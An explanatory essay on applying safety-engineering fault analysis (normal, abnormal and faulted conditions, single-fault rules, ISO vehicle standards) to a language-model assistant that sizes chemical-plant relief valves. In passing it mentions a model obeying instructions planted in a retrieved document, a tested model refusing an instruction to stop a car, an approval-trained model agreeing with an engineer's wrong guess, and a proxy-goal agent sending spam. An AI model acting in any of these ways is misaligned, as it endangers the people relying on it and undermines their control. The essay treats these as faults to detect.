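# Analysing AI assistants under faulted conditions: methods from safety engineering

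## Normal, abnormal and faulted conditions: what the terms mean

Faulted-condition analysis is the part of safety engineering that examines how a system behaves when something in it is broken. It usually comes third, after engineers have examined the design working as intended and then under misuse or stress with every part still intact. They assume a defect somewhere and work out what happens next. The practice developed around electrical equipment, aircraft and nuclear plants, and it applies equally to systems built around learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. The main case here is the assistant based on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in reply to a request.

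### An assistant that sizes relief valves

An AI assistant might help a safety engineer at a chemical plant size relief valves. A relief valve sits on a pressure vessel and opens when the pressure passes a set limit, letting fluid escape before the vessel bursts. To size one, the engineer picks the worst credible event, such as a fire under the vessel, works out how many kilograms per second the valve must release, and converts that flow into an opening area. If the valve is too small, the pressure keeps rising even with the valve wide open, and the vessel may rupture. If it is too large, it can snap open and shut until it damages itself. A relief valve may stay closed for years, so a wrong size can go unnoticed until the pressure passes the limit.

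The assistant has five parts, counting the human:

1. The document index stores the plant's data sheets, drawings and procedures, and returns the passages that best match a query.
2. The language model reads the engineer's request and the retrieved passages, picks out the numbers, chooses the calculation and writes the draft analysis.
3. The calculation tool is an ordinary program containing the sizing equations. It takes numbers from the model and returns a flow and an opening area.
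4. The automatic checker repeats the arithmetic in the draft and tests the units and values against fixed rules.
5. The engineer reviews the draft and signs it, and the plant buys a valve on the strength of that signature.

The checker and the engineer are safeguards. A safeguard is any check, limit, fallback or human review meant to stop a failure from causing harm.

### The three conditions in an equipment standard

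IEC 62368-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for audio, video and computing equipment, provides a working distinction between normal, abnormal and faulted conditions. India adopted the 2018 edition as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Audio / Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment* (2020). Clause 3.3.7 defines the terms, and Annex B sets out tests based on them that a laboratory can run on a printer or an amplifier.

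A normal operating condition represents, as closely as possible, the range of use that people can reasonably expect. Under B.2, testers look for the most unfavourable combination within that range: the worst supply voltage, the highest rated room temperature, the heaviest load from connected equipment and the worst control settings. For mains power, they must allow for at least 10 per cent above and below the rated voltage, unless the maker restricts the equipment to a conditioned supply.

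An abnormal operating condition, which can result from foreseeable misuse, is a temporary condition that is neither normal nor a single fault in the equipment itself. The examples in B.3 include a paper jam, liquid spilled into the machine, a battery inserted backwards and a voltage selector in the wrong position. Testers start from normal operation and apply one abnormal condition at a time. To simulate blocked ventilation, they lay card over the vents, one side of the equipment at a time.

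In a single fault condition, one component, device or safeguard is defective while the equipment otherwise operates normally. Under B.4, testers create this condition by short-circuiting any two leads of a component, disconnecting any one lead, locking the rotor of a cooling fan, or defeating a temperature control in whichever direction is worse. They first study the circuit diagrams and construction, then test only faults that are reasonably likely and that could bypass a safeguard, bring a backup safeguard into action or otherwise affect safety.

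Whether a condition is abnormal or faulted depends on where it starts, and the physics can be identical in both cases. A short circuit across the output terminals, where a user might cause one, is an abnormal condition, while a short circuit inside a capacitor is a fault. If an abnormal condition, such as an overload at the terminals, burns out a component, testers must judge the result as a single fault. Everything that follows directly from a fault counts as part of it, so "single" refers to the cause and not to the amount of damage.

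The standard exempts certain resistors and capacitors from simulated failure if they have passed their own component tests. Its definition of a single fault also excludes failure of a "reinforced safeguard", which must by itself remain effective in all three conditions. Of the assistant's parts, only the calculation tool looks like a plausible candidate for exemption, because engineers can test its equations against known answers.

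The three conditions look like this for a printer and for the example assistant:

| Condition | Printer | Example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | It runs at the top of its voltage range in a warm room. | It receives a long request about a familiar type of vessel. |
| Abnormal | Someone covers the vents. | It receives a request about a boiling mixture that its equations do not cover. |
| Faulted | A capacitor short-circuits. | Its index contains an obsolete data sheet. |

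The pass criteria depend on the type of condition. During an abnormal condition, every safeguard must stay effective, and once normal operation returns, every safeguard must still meet its requirements. Faults need different criteria because the fault may itself be the loss of a safeguard. After a single fault, the criteria therefore focus on protecting people near the equipment. Accessible parts must stay within energy limits that depend on who might touch them. Any flame inside the equipment must go out within 10 seconds without igniting its surroundings. If the fault might have affected protective insulation, the insulation must withstand a high-voltage test.

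In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an ordinary person is someone with no training in the equipment's hazards. During normal and abnormal use, ordinary persons should not be exposed to anything capable of causing pain or injury. Under a single fault, the edition still requires protection against injury, but not against pain.

Designers meet these criteria by layering safeguards. A basic safeguard protects in normal and abnormal conditions, and a supplementary safeguard takes over if the basic one fails. The faulted-condition test checks whether the supplementary safeguard works, which testing with the basic safeguard intact cannot show. In the assistant's case, a relaxed criterion of the same kind might allow a draft to arrive late, or not at all, after a fault, but it could not allow an undersized valve to be fitted to the vessel.

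The scheme continues in IEC publications after the 2018 edition. IEC (2023), the fourth edition, keeps a clause on operating and fault conditions, and IEC (2025), a companion report, still divides Annex B into normal, abnormal and single-fault tests.

Other industries make similar distinctions. Certification rules for large aircraft require that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. IEC 60601-1, the standard for medical electrical equipment, separates "normal condition" from "single fault condition", although the second category also includes some events that IEC 62368-1 would class as abnormal.

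### Where the word "faulted" comes from

The phrase "faulted condition" has an older use in nuclear engineering. Nuclear designers working under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code for boilers and pressure vessels sorted operating conditions into normal, upset, emergency and faulted. A 1970s version of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* directs reviewers to check that an applicant has put each combination of loads into the right category. It also directs them to verify that the plant's relief valves have enough capacity, which is the imaginary engineer's problem.

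The categories still appear in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Service Limits and Loading Combinations for Class 1 Linear-Type Supports* (2013), a guide to the steel members that hold pipes and components in place. Normal conditions are startup, operation, hot standby, refuelling and shutdown. Upset conditions are departures from normal that have a high probability of occurring. Emergency conditions have a low probability of occurring, and faulted conditions are associated with "postulated events of extremely low probability". The code now has four service levels, A to D, and the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for a pressurised-water reactor design, lists the older names as their equivalents.

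The nuclear categories sort events by how likely they are, while the electrical ones, which include a single fault in a printer, sort them by whether something is defective. A very rare event could therefore belong in the nuclear faulted category even if every part of the plant was sound when it began. A sensor that fails every few months would count as a fault in the electrical sense but would be too common for the nuclear faulted category.

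The electrical meaning is more useful for AI assistants because nobody has good failure rates for most of the defects that matter, and some defects, such as a stale document in an index, are probably not rare. A faulted condition is therefore one in which at least one part of the system, or of something it depends on, is defective. Engineers can consider probability later, when they decide which faults deserve attention.

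The nuclear scheme does share one feature with the electrical standard, which is that the limits relax as conditions get worse. Take a steel support in tension, designed by the usual elastic calculation. Let S<sub>y</sub> be its yield strength, the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, and S<sub>u</sub> its ultimate strength, the most it can bear. For level D, the faulted level, designers may multiply the ordinary stress limit by

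the smaller of 2 and 1.167 × S<sub>u</sub>/S<sub>y</sub>, if S<sub>u</sub> is greater than 1.2 × S<sub>y</sub>,

and by 1.4 otherwise. A steel with a yield strength of 250 megapascals and an ultimate strength of 400 would get a factor of about 1.87, subject to a separate cap that guards against buckling. The support may come out of the accident bent, provided that it held.

Limits are relaxed for parts that only have to survive an accident, but not for systems that exist to deal with it, such as the emergency cooling of a reactor core. For the supports of such systems, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the stricter level A or B limits appropriate even under faulted conditions. The earlier review plan likewise requires designers of pumps and valves that must work after an accident to treat the accident's loads as normal loads. The same reasoning applies to the assistant's checker,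 which has to work properly when another part does not.

### Fault, error and failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably in conversation, but engineers who do the same in safety analysis soon make mistakes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual definitions in computing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, whether it is hidden inside the system or visible to the user. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the fault is.

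Suppose that the plant changed the solvent in one vessel two years ago, and nobody removed the old data sheet from the assistant's index. The old sheet is a fault, but it has had no effect since then because nobody has asked about the vessel. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active only when an input causes it to produce an error.

Then the engineer asks for a relief valve to protect the vessel in a fire. The flow that the valve must pass is roughly

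W = Q / λ,

where Q is the heat reaching the liquid and λ is the heat needed to boil off one kilogram of it. Say that the fire delivers 1,200 kilowatts. The new solvent takes 300 kilojoules per kilogram to boil, so the valve must pass 4 kilograms per second. The old solvent took 400, which gives 3.

The index returns the old sheet. This is incorrect service, so the index has failed, although the assistant as a whole has not failed yet. For the language model, the index's failure is an external fault. The model copies 400 into its working, which is an error, and passes the number on. The calculation tool correctly divides 1,200 by 400 and returns 3. The checker repeats the division, gets the same answer, and finds that 400 is within the range its rules allow for solvents. The engineer sees a tidy draft that cites a data sheet, and signs it. The required opening area is proportional to the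 flow if everything else is equal, so the plant buys a valve that is a quarter too small.

Nearly every part in that example did its job. One part's failure became the next part's fault, and the wrong number passed undetected through correct arithmetic and a working checker. The whole sequence still counts as a single fault because it has one cause.

The point at which the system fails depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. If the system is the software alone, it fails when the draft reaches the engineer. If the system includes the engineer, it fails when the engineer signs the draft, and an engineer who notices the wrong solvent before signing prevents the failure. Either choice is defensible, but an analyst who switches between them partway through will count the engineer's review as protection in one place and ignore it in another.

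Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never become failures. The system may contain redundancy, deliberate or accidental, that stops the error, or the wrong piece of state may never matter. For example, if a blocked outlet on the same vessel would require a valve that passes 5 kilograms per second, the engineer will size the valve for that event, and the wrong figure for the fire will not affect the result. However, the old data sheet remains in the index and could cause another error on the next request.

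Failures also differ in whether they are signalled. If the calculation tool had crashed, the engineer would have seen a draft with no number in it and looked for the cause. The stale data sheet caused an unsignalled failure, in which the output looked complete and no warning appeared. Detection mechanisms can also go wrong, either by raising an alarm when nothing has failed or by raising none when something has. Tightening the checker's permitted range for solvents might catch the value of 400, but it would also flag some correct drafts.

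A written specification does not fully settle what counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, which a specification can describe badly. An assistant that meets every written requirement and still recommends the wrong valve has failed, and the fault lies in the specification. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and engineers disagree about whether a wrong answer from a language model reveals a fault when nothing in the model is broken.

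Engineers use two standard methods to trace chains like this one before they happen. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with each part, lists the ways it can fail, and works upward to the effects on the whole system. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as an undersized valve on a vessel, and works downward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

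## What the faulted-condition analysis adds to the other two

A great deal of testing would miss the superseded data sheet in the relief-valve example. With only current documents in the assistant's index, engineers could make a thousand requests and get the correct flow every time without learning anything about the defect, because it would be absent from every test.

### The term that fault-free testing leaves out

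Let H be the harm, here an undersized valve fitted to a vessel. Let x be the situation the assistant meets, which includes the request, the vessel and the way the engineer uses the tool. Let f be the fault state: "none", one particular fault, or one particular combination of faults, so that exactly one value applies at a time. The probability of harm is then

P(H) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(f) × Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x | f) × P(H | x, f).

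In words: how likely each fault state is, times how likely each situation is in that state, times how likely harm is given both, all added up. The analyses of normal and abnormal conditions both set f to "none". They differ only in x, which lies inside the stated range for normal operation and outside it for abnormal conditions. However thorough they are, together they cover one term of the outer sum,

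P(none) × Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x | none) × P(H | x, none),

and the faulted-condition analysis covers the rest.

Faulted conditions can account for most of the risk. Suppose that the data sheet is out of date in 2 per cent of requests and that no other faults exist. The assistant specifies an undersized valve in 1 request in 1,000 when the sheet is current and in 1 in 10 when it is out of date. The total risk per request is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.003, and two-thirds of it comes from the old sheet. Even if the developers made the assistant perfect in every fault-free test, a risk of 0.002 would remain. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern occurs whenever a fault increases the chance of harm by a larger factor than its rarity reduces it.

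The factor P(x | f) is easy to overlook. When a plant changes the solvent in a vessel, the old sheet becomes wrong that day, and the change also gives somebody a reason to request a new valve calculation. Requests about a vessel therefore cluster in the weeks when its documents are most likely to be out of date. An analyst who assumes the same mix of requests with and without the fault will underestimate the risk.

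Researchers who test AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools, have arrived at a similar separation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines fault robustness as

R<sub>fault</sub> = accuracy under injected faults / accuracy under clean conditions,

and measures it apart from robustness to reworded instructions and to changed data formats. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time in clean runs and 72 per cent with faults scores 0.8. The ratio is a rough guide to how much worse P(H | x, f) gets, but it leaves P(f) open. It also gives a missing answer the same weight as a confident wrong one. For a relief valve, that difference may decide whether anyone gets hurt.

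### One request, three analyses

Engineers can reuse much of their earlier work in the faulted-condition analysis, starting with the list of scenarios. *Avoid Pressure Relief System Pitfalls* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE) advises designers to give a reason why each overpressure scenario does or does not apply. A fire applies, for example, because it would boil the vessel's contents. Missing a scenario that applies can leave the relief valve too small whether or not any software is broken, so engineers can use the same list again. They can also keep the severity ratings, because a ruptured vessel injures the same people whatever caused the rupture, and the operating range, because they still need to know which requests are ordinary.

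The engineers lack a list of faults and, for each fault, a path from the defect to the harm. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call modelling the causal links between faults and failures the "underlying science" of safety analysis. The analyst must also establish which part would detect the fault and how soon, and then choose a safe state for the system to move to, such as withholding the draft. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, similarly separates an operational profile, which describes normal and abnormal operation, from a scheme of fault areas, which covers prediction, detection, monitoring, system health and human factors.

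Tracing the paths takes effort, but it can reduce the testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 trial encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Combining these results under the two-out-of-three rule gives a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. To support the same figure by testing the combined system without examining its parts, the engineers would need about 100,000 failure-free stops. The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors miss pedestrians independently.

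The table shows one request under all three analyses. The engineer wants a valve to protect the solvent vessel in a 1,200-kilowatt fire, and the correct flow is 4 kilograms per second.

| | Normal | Abnormal | Faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing | The vessel holds a boiling mixture that the equations do not cover | The index returns the old data sheet |
| Question asked | Does the assistant size the valve correctly? | Does it recognise that its equations do not apply? | Does anything stop the wrong figure before the plant buys a valve? |
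| Assumption | Every part works and the request is in range | Every part works and the request is out of range | One part is defective and the request is in range |
| Evidence | Comparison with hand calculations for many vessels | Trials with requests from outside the range | Trials with the old sheet left in the index, and a trace of where its figure goes |
| Pass criterion | The draft gives 4 kilograms per second | The draft gives no valve size and explains why | The engineer signs nothing based on 3 kilograms per second; a late or missing draft is acceptable |

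The faulted and normal columns contain the same request, word for word, so neither the model nor a tester can tell from reading it that anything is wrong. To decide whether a test passes, engineers judge the draft in the normal case, but in the faulted case they judge how the whole system, including the reviewer, handles a bad draft.

### Counting the cases

Faulted-condition analysis multiplies the number of cases to examine. With 20 scenarios and 12 faults, there are 20 fault-free cases and 20 × 12 = 240 cases with a single fault. Twelve faults make 66 pairs, so there are 20 × 66 = 1,320 cases with two faults. Covering every combination of faults, including none, would require 20 × 2<sup>12</sup> = 81,920 cases.

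Testing a language model takes even more runs because the same request can produce different drafts, so one good run proves little. If an assistant succeeds nine times in ten and its runs are independent, it will succeed ten times in a row only about 35 per cent of the time. Running each single-fault case ten times already takes 2,400 runs.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) builds this repetition into a formal measure, R(k, ε, λ). This is the average probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task when testers alter the task's wording to degree ε and inject faults into the agent's tool calls at intensity λ. Setting ε and λ to zero gives the clean case, and raising both shows whether an agent that copes with each problem separately can also cope with them together. Even a coarse grid requires many episodes. Twenty tasks, three levels of rewording, two fault levels, two agent designs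 and two runs came to 480 episodes for each model. Testing three types of fault separately, and then a mixture, took another 320.

### When one fault at a time is not enough

Engineers usually keep the list manageable with the single-fault rule, which requires the system to stay safe under each fault on its own. They leave out pairs of faults because two independent faults rarely occur together. If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of both is 1 in a million.

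As in the equipment standard, a single fault includes whatever follows from it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) version for reactors, *Single Failure Criterion*, goes further by requiring safety systems to do their job despite any single detectable failure as well as all failures that cause, or result from, the accident they are there to handle. If a pipe break also cuts a power cable, the systems must still be able to tolerate another detectable failure.

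Under Standard 521 of the American Petroleum Institute (API), designers need not size a relief valve for two independent causes of overpressure at once. They call such a pair "double jeopardy", after the rule in American law against trying a person twice for the same offence. *Evaluating Overpressure Scenario Credibility* (2024) lists double jeopardy among the topics still in the standard's seventh edition. Jacek Żaczyński of Poland's Office of Technical Inspection traces the idea in *Przeoczone zagrożenie* ("Overlooked hazard", *Inspektor*, 2025). He argues that analysis teams invoke it too quickly, given that most disasters in process plants have involved several failures, some of them hidden or with a common mechanism.

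Hidden, or latent, failures are the clearest exception. API 521 tells designers to generally treat a latent failure as a condition that already exists, so a second failure counts as the first. PTQ (2022), a refining magazine, gives the example of a bypass valve that operators open only once or twice every few years. The valve could be broken for most of that time without anyone knowing, so finding it broken during an unrelated upset is not double jeopardy.

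Żaczyński's own example shows how much this matters. A vessel is fed from two high-pressure sources, each through its own pressure regulator, and each regulator fails about once in ten years. If nobody notices the first failure, he puts the chance of both being failed together at 0.01 a year. If an alarm sounds and operators make the system safe within four hours, the figure falls to 0.000009. The regulators are equally independent in both calculations, which differ only in the alarm.

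The assistant's checker can fail in this way. Suppose an update to the draft format stops it from reading units. Most drafts are correct, so the absence of warnings looks like approval, and months may pass before the language model confuses kilojoules with kilocalories. This counts as a double fault, but the checker has already failed by then, so the model's mistake is the only new fault needed.

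Shared causes also undermine the rule. In a variant of the vessel example, one controller operates both regulating valves. If it fails and opens them, both sources discharge into the vessel, so designers must size the relief valve for the combined flow. Human error can also be a shared cause. If a procedure tells operators to open several valves in a single step, an operator who skips that step leaves them all closed through one mistake, though it may look like several. The NRC's *Item C-13* records a similar concern about reactors that use the same sensors for control and for protection. If the assistant's model and its checker both took the latent heat from the index, one outdated sheet would give both the wrong value, and multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance of both failing.

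A fault can also coincide with abnormal use. IEC 62368-1 uses separate tests for the two, so neither test covers a blocked vent together with a failed fan. Żaczyński distinguishes simultaneous events, which start together, from concurrent ones, which only overlap. Events are almost never simultaneous, but a fault that lasts for months will overlap with many odd requests. It may also cause them. If the calculation tool is down, a hurried engineer may ask the language model to do the arithmetic itself, which is outside its intended use.

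Nigel Hyatt, a writer on process hazards whom Inspektor quotes, observed that any specific double failure may be extremely rare even though some double failure is quite likely. For example, if each of the 12 faults is independently present 5 per cent of the time, a particular pair is present 0.25 per cent of the time, but at least two faults are present about 12 per cent of the time.

Engineers can keep the single-fault rule as a default and add the pairs it handles poorly, rather than run all 1,320 double-fault cases. If 3 of the 12 faults are latent, 30 of the 66 pairs contain at least one of them, which makes 600 cases. Engineers can also add pairs with a shared cause, treating each pair as a single event. For the faults that last longest, the tests are worth repeating with requests from outside the normal range.

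### Which wrong answers count as faults

The formula requires a sharp line between "none" and everything else, which is hard to draw for a language model. For example, it is unclear whether something has broken when the model invents a value for a latent heat. The car industry has done the most work on this question, in three publications from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

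ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, known as ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, but not the systems' nominal performance. Engineers start from a description of what the system should do, assume that behaviour is safe, and look for departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of an automated car that drives into a pothole at full speed. If nobody has specified that the car must slow down for potholes, this is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no safety measure. The current edition dates from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of the new Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management, opened on 14 October 2026. UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put the release of the full third edition in 2027, with changes for machine learning.

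ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the potholes. It deals with functional insufficiencies, where a system has no faults in the ISO 26262 sense but is still dangerous because its specification or performance falls short. It covers foreseeable misuse but not cybersecurity threats or deliberate abuse. According to its introduction, one could class these insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design, but they are treated separately because engineers reduce them by different means. ISO has listed the standard for revision since 14 October 2025, and a second edition is an approved project.

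ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies both approaches to AI components. It adapts ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to handle insufficiencies, and its safety-analysis method concentrates on insufficiencies. It has been due for revision since 10 February 2026. It has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it would give little direct help in analysing even an assistant used to design cars, let alone one used to design relief valves.

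The choice of category can change the conclusion about the same hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that offers hands-off driving on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving there and the driver accepts. The potential injuries are severe, and the driver can normally keep control. In the malfunction analysis under ISO 26262, these severity and controllability ratings, combined with low exposure, mean the function needs only ordinary quality management, so a team that stopped there would have dismissed the hazard. Under ISO 21448, engineers must assess the remaining risk because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

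Werling and colleagues think the drawbacks of the separation outweigh its benefits in highly automated cars. It works when a driver is ready to take over, because a simple limiter can contain the violent failures and the driver can handle the mild ones. Without that driver, the same components carry both kinds of risk, and engineers have to keep two sets of documents consistent. They propose quantifying every uncertainty and including it in a single risk estimate. The sum P(H) supports their view insofar as a death counts the same whichever term includes it. The labels are still useful for deciding what to do next, since replacing a stale document and improving a weak model are different jobs.

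Invented answers, usually called hallucinations, fit the categories poorly. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues find it unclear whether hallucinations are a technical problem, a failure of alignment with human intent, or both. Other behaviour of intact models is also hard to classify. For example, when the researchers tested four language models in a voice-control program for cars, one refused an instruction to stop. By contrast, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats hallucinated outputs from a perception system as a class of subsystem fault that conventional fault models often overlook. Testers insert the false output where perception passes information to control, without modelling what produced it.

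These positions are compatible once the boundary of the system being analysed is explicit. If that system is the calculation tool alone, a wrong latent heat is an external fault, whether the model invented the number or copied it from an old sheet. An invention by an intact model is a limit of performance when the analysis covers the whole assistant. A workable test is whether any part departs from its written specification or from the version the engineers approved. If one does, the condition is faulted. If none does and the answer is still dangerous, the assistant has a functional insufficiency.

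| Case | What has departed | Classification | Nearest vehicle standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intact model invents a latent heat | Nothing | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The engineer asks an unfamiliar question | Nothing, but the request is out of range | Functional insufficiency exposed by an abnormal condition | ISO 21448 |
| The index returns a superseded document | The contents of the index | Fault | ISO 26262, if the specification requires current documents |
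| The provider changes the model without notice | The model version | Fault | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The model obeys an instruction planted in a document | The document | Fault with a malicious cause | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

The analyst should count the invented number only in the fault-free term of the sum. The engineers should still feed plausible wrong numbers to the checker as if they were faults, because one test then covers both invented numbers and stale sheets.

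A superseded document is a fault only if somebody has required the documents to be current. Otherwise this is the same as the pothole problem, and the specification needs repair first. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of such a requirement, in which a car must update its map at least every 24 hours. If it fails, it is not allowed to drive in full autonomous mode until it gets an update or verifies its position boundaries against an offline copy.

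The silent update counts as a fault even though the new model may well be better, because every result from the normal and abnormal analyses, including P(H | x, none), describes a model that the plant no longer uses. Abbaspour and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of a modified AI system before it goes back into operation. That requirement is hard to meet when, as Feakins and colleagues point out, companies that build on general-purpose models have very little control over how others develop and train them.

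Planted instructions involve two kinds of defect. The document is faulty, and removing it fixes the immediate problem, but the model's tendency to obey it is an insufficiency that will remain when the next document arrives. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats robustness to attacks, including this one, separately from robustness to infrastructure faults. The formula gives a good reason for this separation. An attacker can study the assistant and pick the x for which P(H | x, f) is highest, whereas a worn part fails without regard to x. Average failure rates from random fault tests are therefore of little use for attacks, and the worst case is a better guide.

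### Systems with no specification to depart from

The test above needs a specification or an approved version. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that the most capable systems will have no usable specification of this kind. His colleagues there built equipment such as a sensor package that had to work inside the sun's corona. They knew what it should measure, how often, with how much noise and under what conditions, and could predict its performance from its components' tolerances.

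Byrnes contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that matches the most capable humans. Suppose its owner tells it to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because none existed. An AGI doing similar work would pursue tasks nobody has yet imagined, using methods that do not yet exist. Nobody would know what it should be doing on a given day, which is why it would be valuable. If Byrnes is right, an analyst looking for departures from correct behaviour has nothing to compare the AGI's behaviour with.

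An AGI with real power would have to make acceptable decisions the first time, and he still considers the rigorous practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for achieving that. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the system's motivation or disposition, but admits he does not know how to write it.

A reader of the post replies, drawing on the control-based school of safety engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, that engineers can specify the outcomes to prevent and the states in which those outcomes become possible, without having to specify everything the system does. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, "outdoors in a thunderstorm" is a state to design against, whatever the device is for.

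Byrnes had anticipated something similar, using the prohibition "don't break the law." A clever system that follows the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. Nobody knows how to build a system that reliably follows either the letter or the spirit.

His answer is strong for prohibitions as broad as the law but much weaker for a rule about a relief valve. "No vessel may have a valve that passes less than the required flow" leaves little room for interpretation, and an engineer can check it with a separate calculation. The reader's proposal therefore supplies H, the harm in the formula, without a description of ideal behaviour. It does not supply f, because engineers still need to know what each part looks like when it is sound before they can list faults and trace their effects. They know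 this for the index, the calculation tool and the checker, but for the language model they have only a version number and a record of test results.

That record applies only to the kind of work the tests covered. When another reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, Byrnes compared the idea to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. If an assistant only sizes relief valves, engineers can describe most of the conditions it will face in advance. If plant staff start asking the same assistant to redesign the process, engineers can no longer describe most of those conditions, and the possible harm goes beyond an undersized valve.

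## Which faults to assume in an AI assistant

A fault that the analyst doesn't list adds nothing to the calculated probability of harm. Chip testers avoid such gaps by assuming that any one signal line in a circuit may be stuck at 0 or stuck at 1. A circuit with 1,000 lines then has 2,000 single faults, and a program can list them all. No such method exists for a language model, or for the engineer who reviews its drafts. The analyst has to follow a request through everything that shapes the answer, from the model's training to the engineer's signature, and ask at each point what could be wrong, what error would follow and what the engineer would see.

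### From training to signature

The table lists one fault for each part of the relief-valve assistant. The language model has four rows because its training data, its training objective, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and the software that runs it can each go wrong separately. The row on messages applies if the plant divides the work among several agents, for example one that summarises documents and another that writes the draft.

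| Part | Fault | Error it causes | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Many training documents repeat a wrong constant for one type of valve | The model supplies that constant when the retrieved passages omit it | A plausible number with no source |
| Training objective | Training rewarded drafts that people liked | The model accepts the engineer's mistaken guess that a fire is the worst event | A draft that agrees with the engineer |
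| Model weights | One server has loaded a damaged copy | The next word or digit gets the wrong probability | Gibberish, or one wrong digit |
| Serving software and configuration | A router sends some requests to unsuitable servers | The model reasons poorly on those requests | A weak draft today and a good one tomorrow |
| Retrieval and memory | The memory holds one vessel's heat load under another vessel's name | The model starts from the wrong heat load | The right vessel name above the wrong flow |
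| Calculation tool | After an update, the tool expects joules where the model sends kilojoules | The latent heat is 1,000 times too small | A flow of 4,000 kilograms per second |
| Messages between agents | A summary drops the word "absolute" from a pressure | The drafting agent adds atmospheric pressure a second time | An opening slightly too small |
| Automatic checker | An update has emptied its rule file | Every draft passes | "All checks passed" |
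| Reviewer | After fifty sound drafts, the engineer stops opening the data sheets | A wrong number survives the review | Nothing unusual, and the plant receives a signed analysis |

Only the absurd flow and the gibberish are likely to look wrong. The other entries are silent faults, whose output looks valid. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to model providers, defines a silent failure strictly, as one in which the server returns the web's standard success code and passes every health check, but the answer is still wrong.

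A model trained toward any wrong behaviour has a development fault. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe how this can happen when a model learns a stand-in goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it in use. Their example is an agent that sends spam to maximise "email responses". An analyst will rarely know which stand-in a model has learned, so the list can include a general entry for drafts that lean consistently in some wrong direction. Under the earlier test for faults, this counts as a departure only if somebody has written down the intended behaviour, and is otherwise a functional insufficiency.

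Damaged weights and bad deployments occur in practice. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined several years of incidents at Microsoft and found faulty processors that turned answers into gibberish. They also describe deployment software that discarded the error raised by an invalid model and left that model answering requests. A single flipped bit in memory can also alter a weight.

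A retrieval system can keep serving outdated documents for months. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists one that gave out superseded guidance on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, for 2,880 hours (four months) before anyone noticed. Memory can fail in a similar way. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) found an agent framework that mishandled timestamps when it saved past interactions. An assistant with that defect could mistake last year's solvent for this year's.

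Shah and colleagues sampled 385 faults from 13,602 problem reports and code changes in 40 open-source projects. About two in five were in supporting infrastructure, such as software packages and error handling, which an analyst focused on the model might omit. The most common root cause, behind 101 faults, was a format mismatch between the component that produced a value and the one that used it.

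Messages between agents fail in the same way. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes a manager agent that could not delegate any work because its instructions used the parameter name "request" where the software expected "task". That failure stopped the work, but *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a less noticeable one in a personal assistant that Wu operates. A program picked values out of the model's text by line number, so when the model left out a line, every later value moved up one place. In a relief-valve draft, the same fault could put the flow where the opening area belongs.

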